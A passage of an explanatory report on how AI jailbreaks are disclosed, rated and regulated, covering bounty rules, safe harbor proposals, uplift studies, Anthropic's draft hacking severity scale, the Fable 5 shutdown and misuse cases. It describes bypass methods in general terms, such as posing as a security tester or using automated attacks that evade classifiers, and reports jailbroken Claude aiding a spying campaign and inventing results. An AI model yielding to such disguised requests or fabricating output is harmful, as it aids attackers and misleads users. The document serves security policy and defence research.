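OpenAI also recruits outside experts directly. Its Red Teaming Network, announced in September 2023, pays members to test models in their own fields, often under confidentiality terms. The network is useful for finding problems before a release, but OpenAI chooses the members and the projects. Someone outside it who happens to find a jailbreak needs another way to report it.

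Anthropic has one channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Since May 2025, it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media and forums, even if the person reporting the jailbreak did not discover it.

### Bans and safe harbor

Testing a model's refusals generally means asking for things the usage policy forbids, so a company can close the account of someone who is trying to help. The image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its product reproduced copyrighted film images. Jailbreakers run the same risk. As of 2024, Pliny had received warnings but no ban, which suggests that developers were tolerating him, but he had no assurance that they would tolerate his next account.

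In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. The accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualified for the technical safe harbor, to keep companies from excluding their critics.

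Longpre and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard reports for AI flaws, company reporting programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. These proposals go further than the letter, because legal protection doesn't ensure that anyone reads a researcher's report.

Companies have granted only part of this. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules, but it alone decides what counts as good faith, and the promise doesn't extend to keeping accounts open. The rules also exclude jailbreaks from the programme, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one to the address Anthropic provides has any protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same uncertainty across the industry.

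### What governments have done

Researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201, the US law against breaking digital locks, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it. The Office recognised the value of the research but found that the main obstacles, such as account suspensions and terms of service, didn't come from Section 1201. The decision left researchers dependent on the companies' permission. Petitions for the next round of exemptions were due on 24 August 2026.

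The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the technical half. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. This should help universities and established testing groups, but a pseudonymous hacker with no institution would probably struggle to qualify.

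*Policy Pulse* reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require yearly independent safety audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, starting in 2028. An auditor can examine how a company handles jailbreak reports, but the law as described doesn't give outsiders a way to submit them.

Government institutes also run their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public launch on 9 July 2026. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, many within hours, including some that let the model carry out long tasks to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

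The public therefore learned that the jailbreaks existed, roughly how long they took to find and what they unlocked, without seeing the prompts. Most private bounty participants can't publish even that much. The case shows that a developer can disclose a serious jailbreak without telling attackers how to reproduce it.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic added its new classifier. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes that judgement to Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence than a published CAISI report would be. Anthropic has promised to notify government counterparts about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

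### A shared place to send reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that the ones that do usually demand too much secrecy, and that developers grade the findings themselves by standards nobody else can see. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

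They suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to this silence, because a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence later. This is reasonable, but an understaffed inbox would produce the same automated reply. They also overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes an email address. They could more fairly complain that the sender gets no clear legal protection and no agreed date for publication.

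Each company could adopt their first proposals on its own. Secrecy agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The agreements should also let researchers report to governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish their grading standards, allow appeals to independent experts, keep programmes open all year, and share jailbreak data with one another.

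Later they would create an independent clearinghouse, where a researcher would pass an identity check and submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would grade it with outside specialists, then notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the companies, and release figures on how severe jailbreaks were and how long fixes took.

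The clearinghouse would deal well with jailbreaks that work on several models, and would stop a developer from being the only judge of its own failures. It would also put working attacks on many frontier models in one place, so it would need excellent security. The identity check might put off people like Pliny, whose reports the clearinghouse would most need. And a coordinator with no authority over the companies can only ask them to act. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne has warned that a US government clearinghouse for software flaws could become one that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee".

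In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Its usefulness for jailbreaks depends on whether developers respond to reports sent through CERT/CC.

That same month Pliny withheld a technique he claimed was universal for a disclosure period. Outsiders can't test the claim while he keeps the method private, but the delay gives developers time to respond, which his launch-day posts do not. The existing reporting channels would have offered him different terms. Google would direct him to the feedback button. Anthropic would accept a Fable 5 jailbreak that helped with hacking and let him publish it later, without paying him. OpenAI might pay $50,000 for one that passed its biology test, but only if he accepted the kind of secrecy he has long objected to.

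## How much harm a jailbreak can do

The harm a jailbreak can do depends on its uplift, meaning how much the answer adds to what the person could already do, rather than on how frightening the answer looks. Judging uplift requires knowing whether the answer is correct, whether the person asking could act on it, and what else they could have used.

Published success rates usually don't measure how much harm a jailbreak can do. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got bioweapon information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%. That figure measures how often the safeguards failed, and is weak evidence of whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

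### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

Checking whether real weapons instructions are correct is dangerous and requires an expert. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then jailbreaking the models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs and other sinister topics that the model already tended to refuse.

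The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, counting only the questions it answers. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, for example, accuracy fell from 74% to 32%, a tax of 57%.

The worst of the eight jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while others had almost no effect on accuracy. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of the quality of the answers. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

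Newer models keep much more of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's own models, using five sets of harmless science questions, mostly biology. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. On all five sets, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

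The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question, and more capable models are better at working out what was asked. The methods that lowered performance most in the 2025 tests had a second AI rewrite the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues included none of these. They also found a larger performance loss, about 40%, when a jailbroken model had to carry out a long research task, though they call that result preliminary.

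Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. The set includes one that Pliny posted in 2024, which isn't among the exceptions listed in the paper. The most worrying exception is an automated attack that evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 forbidden biology prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The attack takes considerable resources to run, but developers can no longer assume that a jailbreak strong enough to beat their classifiers will also make the model's answers substantially worse.

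### Whether the answers help people

Correct instructions may still be useless to someone who can't carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little lab experience worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial gives a rough idea of how much a jailbreak that bypassed them could have helped novices at the time.

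AI added little. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people with AI got further through most of the steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

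*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used chat transcripts and lab notebooks to find that bad advice from the models was another cause of the result, which many people had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, which implied a 21% success rate for the hands-on step. Only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded, a rate of up to 41%. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They might therefore provide more uplift, but a new trial is needed to find out.

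Tests done entirely at a computer show large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Earlier results were mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants that found at most mild uplift, and a later trial in which Anthropic's Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53.

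Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. A jailbreak adds no harm when an ordinary question would have worked. It matters more on a model with strict classifiers, where it may be the only way to get the answer.

Together, the biology studies suggest that in 2025 even a perfect jailbreak would have given a novice good written advice but only modest help in the lab. The lab result is more reassuring but also more likely to be out of date. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic lab skills, so a trial of a harder procedure may understate the danger.

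### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Hacking doesn't require laboratory work, and a model can write working attack code and sometimes run it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It uses four criteria to rate a jailbreak as 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

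| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools | other tools do the same | expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | how many targets and kinds of attack it works on | one software flaw | many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | the effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | skilled prompting and many retries | one prompt, first or second try |
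| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can get the technique | a trusted reporter keeps it secret | already public |

The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, and can then raise it but not lower it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring at level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been real, so the grader would go on to score the other criteria, and the jailbreak would get a more serious rating. Now suppose a jailbroken model did the same today. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the model would give an attacker no added capability, and the jailbreak would be rated at level zero.

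Publishing a software flaw therefore lowers the rating of a jailbreak that finds it, because the jailbreak is worth less to an attacker once scanners can find the flaw. Publishing the jailbreak itself raises the rating, but only if it provided some capability gain to begin with. On this scale, a launch-day post by Pliny could be harmless or could make a bad jailbreak worse, depending on what the model produced.

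Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies writing it would also be judged by it. Anthropic has asked for outside comments. Detailed criticism of the draft is hard to find, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave's general complaint about developers grading their own failures applies to it. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders check a rating, but only if they can also see the jailbreak's output.

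A bigger weakness of capability gain is its baseline, which includes other companies' models among the tools an attacker already has. If several developers release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them could score zero. That score fairly describes what one more jailbreak adds, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the models are safe.

### The Amazon report and the US order

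Anthropic had a strong interest in this way of measuring harm because it had just lost its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a jailbreak it considered trivial.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

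The order gave no details of the security concern. Both Anthropic and CyberScoop, a security news site, trace the concern to the Amazon report. Neither mentions Pliny's claim about the same model.

Anthropic then tried the task on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the test is fairly believable because anyone with the report could repeat it on those models. By the severity scale's logic, the jailbreak's capability gain was close to zero.

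The finding still exposed a failure. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit-writing, and its first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws. A government that had just learned of a gap in the safeguards could reasonably have wondered what else would get through, and it had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak's severity.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the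 government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks nearly all uses of Amazon's technique. Tom's Hardware points out that the model can still find the flaws, because the classifier only intercepts requests. The classifier then passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's test. So the fix probably did more to restore the government's confidence than to hinder attackers.

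A jailbreak can therefore do harm even if it helps no criminals. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and the organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost it for two weeks. People who post jailbreaks have some responsibility for such disruption if they exaggerate what they have found. But the episode is weak evidence against posting in public, because as far as the published accounts show, Amazon's report reached the government without anyone posting the technique. Private disclosure can still lead to an overreaction, although it prevents others from copying the jailbreak.

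### Documented misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers jailbroke Claude by hiding the purpose of their requests and pretending to be doing legitimate security testing. However, Claude made up some of its results, including passwords that didn't work.

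Anthropic didn't say whether the attackers had copied a published jailbreak. Lying about one's job is an old trick, and a state-backed group could surely have thought of it on its own. The campaign shows that a jailbreak can contribute to serious harm, but not that public jailbreakers contributed.

The second case comes closer. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. On 31 March 2026, Trim posted six ways to bypass Claude's safeguards on a Russian-language forum, where another user confirmed that they worked. By 21 June he had a product that combined jailbroken Claude, the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning tools to look for weaknesses in websites. He said he had paid a reseller $4 for access to Claude.

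Trim used jailbreaks that he had posted publicly himself. It is unclear whether he invented them or found them elsewhere. He also said that part of the product came from a leaked copy of Fable 5's system instructions. Earlier that month, Pliny had posted what he said were those instructions, but Anthropic publishes them too, and nothing reported so far connects Trim to Pliny's copy. Mascellino names no victims. Security firms also scan websites for holes every day with the same 14 tools, so even the uplift is uncertain.

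Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and biological misuse, but these cases can't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic cautioned that they "aren't typical misuse" and were chosen as the most notable, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. A developer also sees only the misuse it detects on its own service. The evidence that public jailbreaks have caused serious harm is thin, though an attacker who copied a prompt from X would leave little evidence of where it came from.

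### Whether open-weight models make secrecy pointless

People who build and share uncensored models argue that hiding a jailbreak for a closed model protects nobody, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. They are right about the retraining. When Nikolić and colleagues retrained Llama models to undo their refusals, the models kept nearly all their accuracy, more than models keep under many jailbreaks.

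The conclusion follows only if the open-weight model is about as capable as the closed one. If the closed model is more capable, jailbreaking it gives an attacker roughly that extra capability, and keeping the jailbreak secret keeps the extra capability from attackers.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. Before the release, it retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the copy still fell short of o3, a closed model the company already offered. The release therefore weakened the case for keeping jailbreaks of older and weaker models secret, though a jailbroken o3 could still offer more than gpt-oss. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, so the comparison with o3 no longer showed how far gpt-oss was behind the frontier.

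The gap in hacking ability between Anthropic's closed model Opus 5 and open-weight models looked small in one recent test. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on attacking software with flaws whose details were not public, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5 scored 0.600, and the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.593 and 0.519. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133. If those scores are representative, somebody who wants an AI to attack software has little reason to jailbreak Opus 5 instead of using an open-weight model.

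The test may well not show how much harm a jailbreak can do. The researchers chose five software environments from their own areas of expertise, scored at most ten comparisons per model, and ran the agents on different supporting software. They also measured what an AI could do alone, not how much it would help a person.

Opus 5 was also not the strongest closed model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. The differences among closed models can be large. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that the earlier Mythos Preview turned 157 known flaws into working attacks and GPT-5.5 turned 120, with standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit for each flaw. A universal jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level hacking in Fable 5 would probably give an attacker hacking ability that no open-weight model yet offers.

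Trim evidently thought a closed model was still worth jailbreaking, even though he knew of alternatives. His March post recommended Kimi, GLM-5 and another Chinese model for requests that Claude refused, much as Pliny says a seasoned attacker would simply switch models. Yet when Trim built something to sell, he used GLM-5 to write reports and kept jailbroken Claude for the most serious flaws.

The gap widens when a company releases a stronger closed model and narrows as open-weight developers catch up. Keeping a jailbreak secret is therefore most valuable soon after a major release, which is also when Pliny usually posts jailbreaks.
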